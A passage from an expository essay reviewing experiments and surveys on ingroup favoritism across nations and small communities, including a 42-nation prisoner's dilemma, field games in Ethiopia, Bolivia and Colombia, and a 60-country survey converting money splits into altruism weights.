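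Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a new partner and without finding out what earlier partners had done. Four of the partners were compatriots, four came from other nations, and four were of unknown nationality. For half the decisions, participants knew their choice would appear on a public website under a nickname, and for the other half they knew it would stay private.

In 39 of the 42 nations, people gave significantly more to compatriots than to everyone else. The Max Planck Society's *National parochialism is widespread around the world* lists the other three as Poland, Peru and Hong Kong, where the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. The overall effect size was 0.22. If choices follow bell curves, a randomly chosen decision about a compatriot is more generous than one about another partner about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent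 if there were no favoritism. The table gives the same calculation for a few nations.

| Nation | Average share of the 10 units given, all partners | Effect size *d* | Chance that a compatriot gets more than another partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 44% | 0.05 | 51% |
| Bolivia | 49% | 0.15 | 54% |
| Japan | 34% | 0.16 | 55% |
| United States | 48% | 0.23 | 56% |
| China | 36% | 0.38 | 61% |
| Venezuela | 47% | 0.44 | 62% |
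| All 42 nations | 41% | 0.22 | 56% |

In Romano and colleagues' study, Bolivians were the most generous and the Japanese the least, yet both favored compatriots to almost the same degree. General generosity and favoritism toward compatriots therefore seem to be separate. People tended to give more to partners of every kind in countries with a history of less infectious disease, more individualistic values, and more freedom to form new relationships. These results were exploratory, since the researchers had planned their hypotheses around favoritism.

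Contrary to those hypotheses, favoritism did not vary significantly with the rule of law, the effectiveness of government, religiosity, the strength of kinship norms, historical exposure to the Western church, pathogens, or how easily people could form new relationships. Nations with very different cultures showed similar amounts of favoritism, while people within the same nation differed widely. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of favoritism was 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so nationality accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance. Men and less educated people favored compatriots slightly more. The null results for government and disease conflict with the 20-country experiment, perhaps because such conditions affect how people treat a rival team but not how they treat foreigners.

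Romano and colleagues also thought favoritism might occur only in public, because Yamagishi's theory ties it to a person's reputation within the group. People gave a little more to everyone in public, but favoritism was about the same in both settings. This counts against the theory, though not decisively. The nicknames consisted of two letters and two numbers, so no neighbor or employer could have connected a choice with a person. Someone who follows a rule of thumb about group loyalty might also follow it in private.

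### How far the 42-nation result can be trusted

Most participants played for imaginary money. To test whether this mattered, Romano and colleagues randomly assigned participants in Brazil, India and Poland to real or hypothetical payments, and found no significant difference in favoritism. The earlier meta-analysis of 212 experiments also found as much favoritism with real money as without it. But the real stakes were under half an hour's pay, so neither result shows how people would act when the stakes are much larger, such as a house or a national budget.

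The participants came from the online panels of a polling company, which balanced them by age, gender and income. These panels miss people without internet access, and the samples in some countries were still lopsided. In Pakistan, for example, only 24 percent of participants were women. Each person also saw all three types of partner and may have guessed what the experiment was about. Those who did might have hidden their favoritism because they thought it looked bad, or exaggerated it to help the researchers. Nationality is also only one kind of group. Romano and colleagues point out that studies in less industrialized societies have found bigger differences from place to place, perhaps because they used other groups or other games.

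An average can also include people who did the opposite. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) reanalyzed the data and found that 48 percent of participants had given more to compatriots, 32 percent had given more to foreigners and strangers, and 20 percent had treated them alike. The first two groups surely include some people who had no preference, because anyone whose gifts vary a little from one decision to the next will end up in one of them by accident. Like the 60-country survey, the experiment supports the claim about national averages but not the claim that nearly everyone favors insiders.

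### More help for insiders, or harm to outsiders

The experiment included partners of unknown nationality to show why people give more to compatriots than to foreigners. If people give foreigners less than they give an unidentified stranger, they may be biased against foreigners. If they treat the two about the same and give compatriots more, they are favoring compatriots. Romano and colleagues found the second pattern. Balliet and colleagues had concluded from the earlier experiments that favoritism comes from helping the ingroup more, not from wanting to harm the outgroup.

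One weakness of the comparison is that participants who have just read about partners from many countries might assume that an unidentified stranger is a foreigner too. They would then treat strangers and foreigners alike even if they disliked foreigners. A prisoner's dilemma, like the $1,000 question, also has no separate option for doing harm, a limit that Romano and colleagues acknowledge.

Romano, Gross and De Dreu ran a contest in which people could take money from each other. An attacker and a defender each had 10 units and decided how many to spend. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took whatever the defender had left. Across 51 nations, people spent more on both attacking and defending against compatriots than they did with foreigners or strangers. The researchers had predicted that people would go easier on compatriots. Some animal species also fight their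 neighbors harder than they fight strangers, which biologists call the nasty neighbor effect.

In a further experiment, 400 people in the United Kingdom played both this contest and a trust game. They trusted compatriots more but also attacked them harder, and the two tendencies were unrelated across individuals. So the same person can favor insiders when sharing and fight them when competing for resources. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that favoritism toward insiders and hostility to outsiders go together. However, spending in the contest also depends on what players expect from an opponent, so the result doesn't show that people cared less about their compatriots.

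People are less kind to groups they see as opponents. *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group* (Gershon and Fridman, 2022) challenges the view that ingroup love explains most discrimination. Someone who gives the other side an altruism weight of zero or more should prefer to see it gain than to see their own side lose, so a preference for harming one's own group suggests a negative weight. People might also have strategic reasons for this preference, since money or support given to a political opponent may later hurt their own side, or they may not want to be seen as helping the enemy.

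### Separating concern from expectations

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to measure both what players want for each group and what they think each group will do. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, measured both in 973 US supporters of the Democratic Party, using Republicans as the outgroup. To measure concern, they had participants make a series of choices between money for themselves and money for another person, once for a Democrat and once for a Republican. They emphasized that these choices could not affect what anyone else did.

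The Democratic participants valued the welfare of both Democrats and Republicans. The study measures concern as an angle, which averaged 0.47 for Democrats and 0.31 for Republicans. By a rough conversion, participants valued a dollar for a fellow Democrat at about 50 cents of their own money and a dollar for a Republican at about 32 cents. On that estimate, a typical Republican's welfare counted about 0.6 times as much as a Democrat's, which is clearly less but well above zero. Participants who cared more about Democrats also tended to care more about Republicans (a correlation of 0.52), whereas Sumner's view of loyalty and hatred implies the opposite.

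The next day, the same people played a game between two groups of three. Each player had 100 units and could keep them or put them into either of two pools. A unit in the cooperation pool gave half a unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player. A unit in the harm pool did the same, but also took half a unit from every member of the other group. Since the harm pool gave the player's group no extra benefit, someone who contributed only to help their own group and had any positive concern for the other would never use it.

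On average, players kept 44 percent of their units, put 36 percent into cooperation and used 19 percent for harm. They made each decision twice, once assuming the other group's attacks would take effect and once assuming the experimenters would cancel them. They used 22 percent for harm under the threat of attack and 17 percent without it. Players who expected the Republicans to attack did more harm themselves under threat, but that expectation made no significant difference when there was no threat.

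Players' expectations of their own side predicted harm better. Those who expected relatively little harm from other Democrats (one standard deviation below the average) spent about 13 units on harm themselves, and those who expected relatively more (one standard deviation above) spent about 27. Caring more about Democrats did not make players more likely to harm Republicans, but caring less about Republicans did. Together, players' beliefs about what others would do explained 19 percent of the variance in harm, and their concern for the two groups explained 5 percent.

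Columbus and colleagues call this pattern parochial reciprocity, meaning that people retaliate on behalf of their group, sometimes before anyone has attacked it, but most do not set out to hurt outsiders for its own sake. They cite earlier experiments with the same game in which most people declined to harm the other group, even when the groups had a history of conflict. Their own results do not fit the theory perfectly, because players still spent 17 percent of their money on harming people who could not harm them. Beliefs and preferences together also explained only about a fifth of the variance. Some players may have spread their money over all three options without much thought, and others may have enjoyed hurting Republicans.

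People also treat some outsiders better than others. *Beyond ingroup favoritism* (2025), a University of Cologne study of 25 nations, found that people were more generous toward nations they saw as similar to their own. *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes experiments with more than 1,100 people, including soccer fans, supporters of American political parties and members of indigenous communities in Ethiopia. People who had personally experienced violence or threats were more helpful toward their ingroup. How willing people were to disadvantage an outgroup depended mainly on how intense they believed the conflict with that group was, so the same person could be hostile to one outgroup and friendly to another.

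## Field studies in small and mixed communities

Participants in most of these experiments never had to deal with the other group again. People in many rural communities can't avoid the other group, because it includes their neighbors, customers, in-laws or enemies. Researchers have run similar games in several such communities, where favoritism and hostility should be easier to see if online players are hiding them or have never had much reason to feel them.

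### Outsiders as victims and offenders

*Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes an experiment by the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, who were not hostile to each other. One player, the divider, received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and chose how much to give to a recipient who had nothing. An observer with 5 kina could then spend 1 or 2 kina to punish the divider, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. Players knew which group the others belonged to, but not who they were.

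Observers spent money to punish stingy dividers in every combination of groups, and spent more when the split was stingier. They punished much harder when the recipient belonged to their own group, and hardest when the divider also came from outside it. Dividers gave more to recipients from their own group. They were less likely to share equally when the observer came from their group, because they correctly expected leniency.

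The experiment found clear favoritism, but how harshly players treated outsiders depended on what the outsiders had done and to whom. Observers punished relatively little when the divider and the recipient both belonged to the other group, even though each kina they spent would have destroyed three of that group's. Punishing an outsider who cheats an insider therefore looks more like retaliation, or a warning that the group protects its members, than a simple wish to hurt the other group. Players also applied a weaker version of the sharing rule to outsiders, which does not fit well with theories that altruism evolved because cooperative groups replaced others. The two groups were at peace, so the results may not apply to enemies.

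### Generosity to distant strangers

In *Risk buffering and resource access shape valuation of out-group strangers*, Pisor and Gurven (2016) studied 150 adults from three farming populations in lowland Bolivia, using a game in which players had a possible reason to be kind to outsiders. The Tsimane' mostly marry one another, and few speak fluent Spanish. The Mosetén, who speak a related dialect, have better roads and often marry outsiders. The third population, nicknamed Intercultural, is mainly migrants from the highlands and their descendants.

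Each participant saw photographs of six strangers, three from an ethnic or religious group the participant felt part of and three from one the participant did not. Three coins lay on each photograph and three more in front of the participant, who could move any of the coins. The 21 coins were worth about a third of a day's wage. Recipients would learn who had given them money and how much, unless the giver preferred to stay anonymous.

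Participants gave away 74 percent of the money. Each insider received 2.94 coins on average and each outsider 2.20, about three-quarters as much. But the populations differed. *When to diversify, and with whom?* (Pisor and Gurven, 2018), a later analysis of 200 people, reports that among participants who saw photographs of outsiders, 32 percent of the Tsimane' gave them nothing, compared with 9 percent of everyone else. Other Bolivians have often discriminated against the Tsimane', who have responded by withdrawing from contact. The Tsimane' are also poorer, so the coins may have mattered more to them. A refusal to give could therefore mean hostility, indifference or need.

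Pisor and Gurven suspected that people are generous to outsiders partly because a friend elsewhere is useful. A drought or flood that ruins one household's crops usually ruins the neighbors' crops too, but a friend far enough away may still have food. *Distinguishing Intergroup and Long-Distance Relationships* (Pisor and Ross, 2022) gives the example of the San of southern Africa, who kept exchange partners up to 200 kilometers away and went to stay with them when food ran short at home. Distant friends can also help people get things they can't find nearby, such as tools, market goods or a well-paid job.

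If this is right, people who lack such things should give more to outsiders, but the evidence is mixed. Pisor and Gurven found that people who thought themselves worse off than their neighbors did give outsiders more, but the result was statistically weak. Household income made no significant difference, and owning fewer market goods mattered only among the Tsimane'. People who had been ill in the past month gave each outsider 0.90 coins less, a large drop from an average of 2.20, perhaps because a new friendship is a risky investment for someone already in trouble. Those who had lived in more places gave outsiders more. Stereotyping the other group as uncooperative had no detectable effect. With this many comparisons and only 150 people, some of the associations could easily be due to chance.

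Participants also seemed to look for different qualities in insiders and outsiders. Pisor and Gurven report that participants gave more to strangers they considered good people, but that seeming trustworthy helped only insiders. Insiders who looked wealthy received less than those who looked poor, whereas outsiders who looked moderately wealthy received more. That fits a search for useful contacts, but participants described the strangers only after dividing the coins and may have been justifying their choices.

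Anne Pisor later concluded that she had confused group membership with distance, because a stranger in rural Bolivia nearly always lives far away, whatever their group. When she returned in 2017 to the Mosetén and Intercultural communities, 65 percent of participants said they would look outside their community for help finding a good job. Many had friends in the capital, La Paz, who put them up, helped them with paperwork and sent them goods in exchange for fresh fruit. Participants often had to guess these friends' ethnic group. The insurance motive had less support. When floods cut the roads and telephone lines in 2014, people couldn't reach their distant friends and relied on their own animals and stored rice, the government and bank loans. Generosity to outsiders in these communities may therefore be partly an investment, which would make it a poor guide to how people treat outsiders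 who have nothing to offer them.

### Enemies and neutral neighbors

None of these groups were at war. To study the effect of enmity, Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch recruited 192 men from three groups in Ethiopia's South Omo Valley for *Ingroup Love Drives Ingroup Bias Within Natural Groups*. Two of the groups, the Nyangatom and the Daasanach, are herding peoples who have long raided each other for livestock and revenge. The Nyangatom word for the Daasanach means "enemy." The third group, the Highlanders, are recent migrants of mixed ethnicity who work for wages or keep shops, and are on neutral terms with both.

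Three players began with 10 tokens each. Two of them decided separately whether to take the tokens of the third, the victim, who had no say. If both chose to take, each finished with 15 tokens and the victim with none. Otherwise everyone kept 10. Each man made four anonymous decisions, one for each combination of partner and victim, either of whom could be an insider or an outsider. The outsiders were enemies for half the men and neutral for the other half.

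| Partner | Victim | Took when the outgroup was neutral | Took when the outgroup was an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Insider | 44% | 50% |
| Outsider | Insider | 30% | 37% |
| Either | Outsider | about 97% | about 97% |

Favoritism was very strong, and enmity did not significantly affect it. More than a third of the men were willing to join an enemy in robbing one of their own people, an act the researchers compare to treason. About 27 percent took from everyone, and only two of the 192 men never took from anyone.

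*Are strangers just enemies you have not yet met?*, the published version of the study, attributes the favoritism to concern for insiders and no concern for outsiders. The claim of no concern for outsiders is too strong. Suppose the partner and the victim are both outsiders. If the player takes 10 tokens from the victim, he gets 5 and the partner gets 5, so he is in effect choosing between 5 tokens for himself and 5 for an outsider. If he counts every token as equally valuable, he will take whenever he cares more about himself than about the outsider. As with the $1,000 question, we cannot tell from his choice whether he gives the outsider a large altruism weight or none.

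By the same arithmetic, the men's restraint toward insiders is more impressive. Over half refused to rob an insider even with another insider as their partner. Unless extra tokens mattered much less to them than the first ten, they were valuing an insider's money at least as much as their own. A rule against stealing from one's own people would explain this more naturally than a finely graded concern for their welfare.

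Doğan and colleagues also acknowledge that nearly everyone robbed neutral outsiders, which left almost no room for the men to treat enemies worse. The study therefore can't show whether enmity reduces concern for outsiders, although it suggests that facing an enemy doesn't make men kinder to their own side.

The men's own group made more difference. Highlanders took from insiders more often than the Nyangatom and Daasanach herders did, and 44 percent of Highlanders took from everyone, compared with 21 percent of the herders. The working paper attributes this to the herders' stronger group identity, and the published abstract to their homogeneity. The study included only one mixed group, so the cause could equally be migration, shopkeeping or anything else that sets the Highlanders apart.

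A better test of hostility removes the player's own profit from the decision. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) did this by having people divide money between an insider and an outsider while receiving none themselves. Their five samples included the soccer fans and American party supporters mentioned earlier, as well as Nyangatom. About half of the 2,156 measurements showed equal concern for both sides, and about 43 percent showed what the researchers call weak parochialism. All other patterns, including strong parochialism, made up about 6 percent. Four of the five samples came from industrialized countries, so these totals are weak evidence about Ethiopia. But Nyangatom who lived close to their enemies were no more parochial than those who lived far away.

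Conflict had different effects in Northern Ireland. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, studied Catholics and Protestants there using school and charity donations and "lost" letters, which researchers leave in public places to see whether passers-by return them. Conflict was associated with smaller donations to the other side's schools and fewer returns of letters connected with the other side. It was not associated with more cooperation within the group, contrary to what Sumner's theory and the war-based model predict. Socioeconomic position predicted helpfulness better than conflict did.

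In Kenya, Romano and colleagues repeated their contest between attackers and defenders with the Luo and Kikuyu, who have a history of conflict, and the Kamba and Luhya, whose relations have been more peaceful. People spent more on defending themselves against members of their own group than against outsiders or strangers. They also spent slightly more on attacking insiders, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The history of conflict did not change the pattern.

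### Who seems to need help

Ross and Pisor's Colombian study gave its 230 adult players the most direct opportunity for harm, because they could pay to cut a neighbor's payout. Both of its communities have an Afrocolombian majority and a smaller number of Emberá, an Indigenous people. One is on the Pacific coast, in a district where Afrocolombians are 84 percent of the population. The other is inland, in a district where the Emberá outnumber Afrocolombians.

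At least half the players in each community spent nothing on harming anyone. On average, players spent 16 percent of their stake on harming others on the coast and 9 percent inland. They showed no clear tendency to choose victims from either ethnic group, but they were more likely to choose wealthy people. When players handed out coins as gifts, however, both Afrocolombians and Emberá gave more to their own group in both places.

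In a third game, every photograph had a 500-peso coin on it, which the player could pocket or leave for the person shown. Inland, members of both groups took coins more often from the other group than from their own. On the coast, the Emberá did the same, but most Afrocolombians were more likely to leave coins for the Emberá than for fellow Afrocolombians. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences such as wealth and hunger, which suggests that coastal Afrocolombians left coins for the Emberá because the Emberá were poor.

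Interviews support that explanation. People in both communities said that those who are better off should give to those in need. Afrocolombian households had on average about 3.7 times the wealth of Emberá households in both places, but everyone agreed about who was poorer only on the coast, where the Emberá lived at the edge of a landfill. Inland, many Afrocolombians assumed that their Emberá neighbors were comfortable because a nearby self-governing Emberá territory was doing well. They often turned down requests for help, and some Emberá players said they took coins from people who had refused them in the past. On this account, the two communities follow the same rule but hold different beliefs about who is in need, and a mistaken belief about who is rich was enough to produce favoritism and resentment.

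The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. It is based on only two communities, which also differ in the relative size and power of the groups, and some of the evidence about inland Afrocolombians' beliefs comes from informal conversation. Even inland, a substantial share of Afrocolombians left more coins for the Emberá than for their own group. Ross and Pisor expect that these people live near Emberá families or have Emberá friends, and so know how poor the Emberá are, but they have not yet measured this.

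### How often neighboring groups fight

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 1996 that ethnic groups normally live in peace with each other, and that scholars had missed this because they mainly studied places where violence broke out. Fearon later counted 822 ethnic groups in 160 countries that each made up at least 1 percent of their country's population. These groups form at least 1,700 pairs that share a country, and only a small fraction of such pairs are fighting at any one time.

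In the former Yugoslavia between 1990 and 1993, attacks involving civilians were more common where Serbs and Muslims were similar in number and where the Muslim population was growing faster. Trade between groups can reduce violence. Saumitra Jha found that South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other places, although they were more mixed. Hindus and Muslims in these ports had profited from each other's business for centuries, and Jha argues that they developed lasting institutions to protect this trade.

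However, peace is only weak evidence of goodwill. Groups may leave each other alone because they fear retaliation or the police, or because they seldom meet. Counting pairs of groups also hides how much damage a single conflict can do. In Rwanda, where Hutu and Tutsi had lived side by side for generations, Hutu militias killed several hundred thousand people within months in 1994. Even there, some Hutu hid Tutsi in their homes, and militias murdered many moderate Hutu for defending their neighbors. Hostility therefore seems unusual and dependent on circumstances, but it can be catastrophic.

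### How far favoritism is universal

Favoritism appeared in some form in Papua New Guinea, Bolivia, Ethiopia and Colombia, and on average in nearly all of the 42 nations. This supports fairly well the claim that every society favors insiders on average, though not in every kind of decision. Coastal Afrocolombians favored their own group in friendships and gifts, but not reliably when they shared food or had a chance to take coins. The evidence again contradicts the claim that every individual favors insiders. About a quarter of the men in Ethiopia robbed insiders and outsiders alike, and 12 percent of the Bolivians who saw both kinds of stranger left the coins as they found them, with three for everyone. The claim that everyone wishes to harm outsiders has the least support, because most people in Colombia declined to pay for harm and those who did pay showed no clear ethnic preference.

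Differences between games can easily be mistaken for differences between peoples. Coastal players in Colombia had 15 coins to distribute among 115 photographs, so most people would get nothing however much the player cared about them. The taking game had a coin for every photograph, so a player could spare everyone. The giving game therefore shows whom players put first, while the taking game shows whom they are willing to take from. Someone who cares half as much about outsiders as about insiders might give outsiders nothing in the giving game and take nothing from them in the taking game.

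The Bolivian and Ethiopian games differed too much for their results to show that Bolivians are kinder. The Bolivian game used photographs, which tend to make people more generous, and most givers let the recipients learn their names. Pisor and Gurven found that givers who did so gave more to insiders and outsiders alike, although the earlier analysis of 150 people had found no such difference. The coins also began in equal piles, which may have suggested that an equal split was proper. The Ethiopian players were anonymous, saw no faces and profited by taking.

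How people act in a game may also differ from how they act in daily life. During the 2017 visit to Bolivia, Pisor asked 125 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical friends, described on cards by their location, ethnic group, religion, wealth and character. Pisor and Ross report that participants preferred friends from their own ethnic and religious groups and slightly preferred friends from their own community, even though many relied on friends far away. Sixty-three of the participants had also played the earlier coin game, and their choices in the two tasks were unrelated. Some picked one trait at the start and used it to decide every pair, and others may have guessed that the researcher was interested in ethnicity. A task that shows people group labels can therefore exaggerate how much they care about those labels. In Colombia, the games matched daily life better, at least for the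 coastal Afrocolombians as a group. They spared the Emberá in the taking game, and their reports of gifts of food and money in the previous month showed no reliable preference for their own group.

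## A 60-country survey of insiders and strangers

To find out which peoples favor insiders most, researchers have to give the same choice to representative samples in many countries, because games that change from one community to the next don't allow that comparison. Cappelen and colleagues did this with a question about dividing $1,000. Their survey can also be used to convert favoritism into rough altruism weights.

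### Six choices between two people

The polling company Gallup added the questions to its 2020 World Poll. Interviewers dialed random telephone numbers, except in India and Pakistan, where they met people in person. The 60 countries have 85 percent of the world's population and include 11 in sub-Saharan Africa.

The interviewer first asked each respondent two questions, drawn at random from five, about how much of the $1,000 they would give to an insider "if the rest goes to a random stranger" from their own country. The five versions named a relative, a friend, a neighbor, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background as the insider. Everyone then answered the question about a compatriot and a foreigner, which counts as much in the overall score as the other two answers combined.

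On average, respondents gave the insider 63.4 percent. In 55 of the 60 countries, they favored relatives most. They were more even-handed when the insider only shared their religion or ethnicity. They also favored compatriots they had never met. In the average country, foreigners got 37.5 percent when paired with a compatriot, almost the same as the 38.1 percent that domestic strangers got when paired with relatives, friends and other insiders.

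Half of all answers were even splits, and 15 percent gave the insider everything. When Cappelen and colleagues averaged each person's answers, about 27 percent of people came out at an even split, 60 percent favored insiders without always giving them everything, 6 percent gave insiders everything every time, and 7 percent gave slightly more to the stranger. About 26 percent split evenly every time, so the 27 percent probably includes a few people whose unequal answers canceled out.

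### From dollars to altruism weights

Cappelen and colleagues interpret the answers with the model introduced earlier, in which the good that money does grows with its logarithm. The respondent gives a weight α_G to the insider's welfare and α_S to the stranger's. If the insider gets a share *x* of the total, the respondent chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

α_G ln(*x*) + α_S ln(1 − *x*)

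A little more money for the insider adds to the sum at a rate of α_G/*x*, and a little more for the stranger adds to it at a rate of α_S/(1 − *x*). The best split makes the two rates equal, so that no transfer between the two people can improve on it. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = α_G / (α_G + α_S)

The insider's share is the insider's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Someone who cares three times as much about a friend as about a stranger gives the friend 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent.

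We can also infer the stranger's weight, as a fraction of the insider's, by dividing the stranger's share by the insider's share. At the overall average, this is 36.6/63.4, or about 0.58. It is about 0.35 in China, where respondents gave about 26 percent to the more distant person, and about 0.85 in Ethiopia, where they gave 46 percent.

These figures depend on the logarithm, which implies that doubling the money someone receives halves the good done by the next dollar. That good could fall faster or slower. The table shows how much the weights change if doubling the money cuts that good to a quarter, or only to 71 percent.

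| Average answer | Share to the more distant person | Weight if doubling halves the next dollar's value | Weight if it cuts the value to 25% | Weight if it cuts the value to 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| All respondents | 36.6% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ethiopia | 46% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The order of the countries stays the same whichever assumption is right, but the weights are uncertain, especially the low ones. They also describe an imaginary person who gave the average answer. If half the people in a country split evenly between insiders and strangers and the other half gave everything to insiders, strangers would get 25 percent on average, which implies a weight of 0.33, even though half the people would have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of zero.

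A domestic stranger counts for about 0.62 as much as a typical insider, and a foreigner for about 0.60 as much as a domestic stranger. These ratios come from two kinds of question, but the model lets us multiply them, which gives a foreigner about 0.37 of the weight of a typical insider. No respondent was directly asked to choose between a foreigner and an insider.

These weights are all relative. Someone who cares deeply and equally about everyone would split the money evenly, as would someone who barely cares about anyone, and both would count as perfect universalists. Respondents could not keep any of the money, so the survey does not measure how much they would give up for a stranger.

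### What people think is right

People might favor insiders while believing that they shouldn't, just as people overeat or put off saving. To test this, the researchers instead asked half the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. Their average share for insiders was only 0.6 percentage points lower than the other half's. Telling some of these respondents that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference, so favoritism doesn't seem to come mainly from a belief that insiders are more deserving.

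*Moral universalism*, a VoxEU summary for general readers, concludes that most of the variation in how people divide the money reflects disagreement about what is right. Some people think they owe more to their own, as Burke did, and others think they owe everyone the same. If that is correct, appeals to conscience alone may do little to reduce favoritism, because many people believe it is right.

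The evidence for this is decent but indirect. Each respondent heard only one version, so the survey can't show whether any individual's behavior matched their principles. Some people may also have treated the ordinary question as a moral one, since an interviewer was listening and the money was imaginary. They might have found it harder to follow those principles with real money and a cousin asking for help.

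### Age, sex, education and politics

Women gave the more distant person about 2.1 percentage points more than men did, and people younger than their country's median age gave about 1.9 points more than older people. Both gaps were similar in rich and poor countries. Religious people gave 1.2 points less than others, and richer people gave slightly less than poorer ones. All these differences are small compared with the average of 37 percent.

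The relationship of education and city life to universalism varied between countries. In rich Western countries, people with a college degree were somewhat more universalist than those without one, as the researchers had predicted from earlier Western data. In low- and middle-income countries they were less universalist, and in rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and Israel, a degree made no clear difference. City dwellers were more universalist than other people in high-income countries and less universalist in poorer ones. If education widens people's sympathies, as Western studies often suggest, the effect may come from something particular to Western education. Alternatively, universalist people in the West may be more likely to go to college.

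Cappelen and colleagues also asked each respondent for their opinion on two of six political issues. Universalists were more likely to support reducing inequality, helping the poor abroad, protecting the global environment and admitting immigrants to the country, and less likely to want a strong military. They were not clearly more welcoming to immigrants in their own neighborhood. On a four-point scale, someone who split the money evenly was 0.06 to 0.17 points more favorable to these left-wing policies than someone who gave strangers nothing. The difference is modest, but often as large as the one between people with and without a degree.

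Political views also varied with the kind of universalism. People who were even-handed between insiders and other compatriots tended to favor reducing inequality at home. Even-handedness between compatriots and foreigners was unrelated to views on domestic inequality, but it was the better predictor of support for the global poor and opposition to a strong military.

These links were about twice as strong in the rich West as in other rich countries, and universalism explained very little about political views in low- and middle-income countries. Perhaps Western politicians campaign more on questions of "us" and "them," so that voters sort themselves by how universalist they are, or people elsewhere may choose their politics on other grounds. The survey can't separate these explanations.

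Even in the West, how people divide their own money is an imperfect guide to what they want from government. Athias and Ventelou, in *Universalism Across Private and Collective Allocation Channels*, asked 1,017 people in France to split €40 between two residents, one French and one not. Respondents also said how the French state should split €40 in money and €40 in health care. Their answers were closely related, but they gave the non-French resident up to 10 percent less when the state was paying. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test cut that resident's share more. Men and, for health care, people on the political right moved in the opposite direction.

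### Why countries might differ

Universalism was high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America and low in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe. However, a respondent's country explained only 8.4 percent of the variance in the overall score. A rough calculation that assumes normally distributed answers suggests that a randomly chosen Ethiopian would give the more distant person a larger share than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would about 85 percent of the time. For two countries picked at random, the respondent from the more universalist country would give more only about 60 percent of the time. Some of the variation within countries must come from careless answers and recording errors, so the true share explained by country may be somewhat higher.

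Cappelen and colleagues compared the country averages with several possible causes and consequences of universalism. The table gives the correlations before and after they adjusted for income per person.

| National characteristic | Correlation with universalism | Correlation after allowing for income |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of ancestral kinship ties | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Marriage between cousins | −0.32 | −0.44 |
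| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reliance on irrigation by ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Trust in insiders minus trust in outsiders | −0.41 | −0.64 |

The first four rows test the idea that moral feelings adapt to the way people make a living. Where people farm, trade and borrow within an extended family, they have good reason to put relatives first and to teach their children to do the same. The medieval Western Church broke up many such families in Europe, which might explain why Christian countries are more universalist. Irrigation would lead people to favor their neighbors, because a farmer cannot build and maintain the canals for a rice paddy alone, while a farmer who relies on rain needs less help.

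All four correlations are in the direction these theories predict. But countries that share one of these features often share the others, along with a region, a climate and a colonial history, so we can't tell from the correlations which feature matters. The Western Church alone doesn't explain the link with Christianity, since Ethiopia, the most universalist country, has an ancient Orthodox church that grew up outside it.

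The last row of the table concerns what social scientists call the radius of trust. In the World Values Survey, a separate series of polls, people report how much they trust their family, neighbors and acquaintances, and how much they trust foreigners, people of another religion and people they meet for the first time. The gap between these two kinds of trust is smaller in more universalist countries. Perhaps people trust strangers more where strangers treat them well, or people who trust strangers come to care about them. Either way, the result is good evidence that the $1,000 question measures something real, because the trust figures come from different respondents answering different questions.

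### Experience of democracy

Democracy might encourage universalism because citizens who choose their leaders together may come to see one another as equals. Comparing countries gives weak evidence for this, since universalist peoples may also be better at establishing democracy. Cappelen and colleagues therefore compared people of different ages within countries. Younger Spaniards, for example, have spent more of their lives under democracy than older Spaniards, while in Venezuela, where democracy has eroded, older people have spent more of their lives under it. If democracy promotes universalism, the gap in universalism between young and old should differ between the two countries.

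The researchers scored about 55,000 people from 0 to 10 on the average level of democracy during their lifetimes. Among people of the same age, and after allowing for general differences between countries, each extra point was associated with giving the more distant person a share 0.38 percentage points larger. A lifetime of full democracy, compared with none, would add about 3.8 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between women and men. In a second test, among 2,741 migrants, those from more democratic countries were more universalist than other migrants in the same country.

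The researchers call this evidence tentative, and I would not put much weight on it. They had not planned the analysis in advance, and the age comparison is statistically significant only with a correction to the data described below. People who leave a dictatorship may also differ from those who stay. Even if the effect is real, it seems to apply mainly within a country's borders. Migrants from democracies were more even-handed between insiders and other residents of their new country, but not clearly so toward foreigners.

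### Are rich Western countries unusual?

A well-known theory predicts that people in rich Western countries are among the most universalist in the world. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, describe Western populations as unusually individualistic, trusting of strangers and low in ingroup loyalty. Joseph Henrich, a co-author, developed the argument in a 2020 book. Both works trace these traits to the Church's effect on the family.

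The survey contradicts the part about loyalty. Norway scored highest in the rich West, but 16 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia scored higher. Germany and France were in the bottom third, below Ukraine and South Africa. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24, which could be due to chance). This pattern came entirely from the questions about domestic strangers. National income was unrelated to how people divided money between compatriots and foreigners, although Western Europeans scored relatively high on that question.

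Much of the theory could still be right. Among countries with similar incomes, those with looser kinship ties were more universalist, as Schulz and colleagues would expect. Westerners may also be unusually generous to strangers without being unusually impartial. In the 42-nation prisoner's dilemma, Romano and colleagues found that people in nations with longer exposure to the Western Church gave more to every kind of partner but favored compatriots no less.

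### Imaginary money and reversed answers

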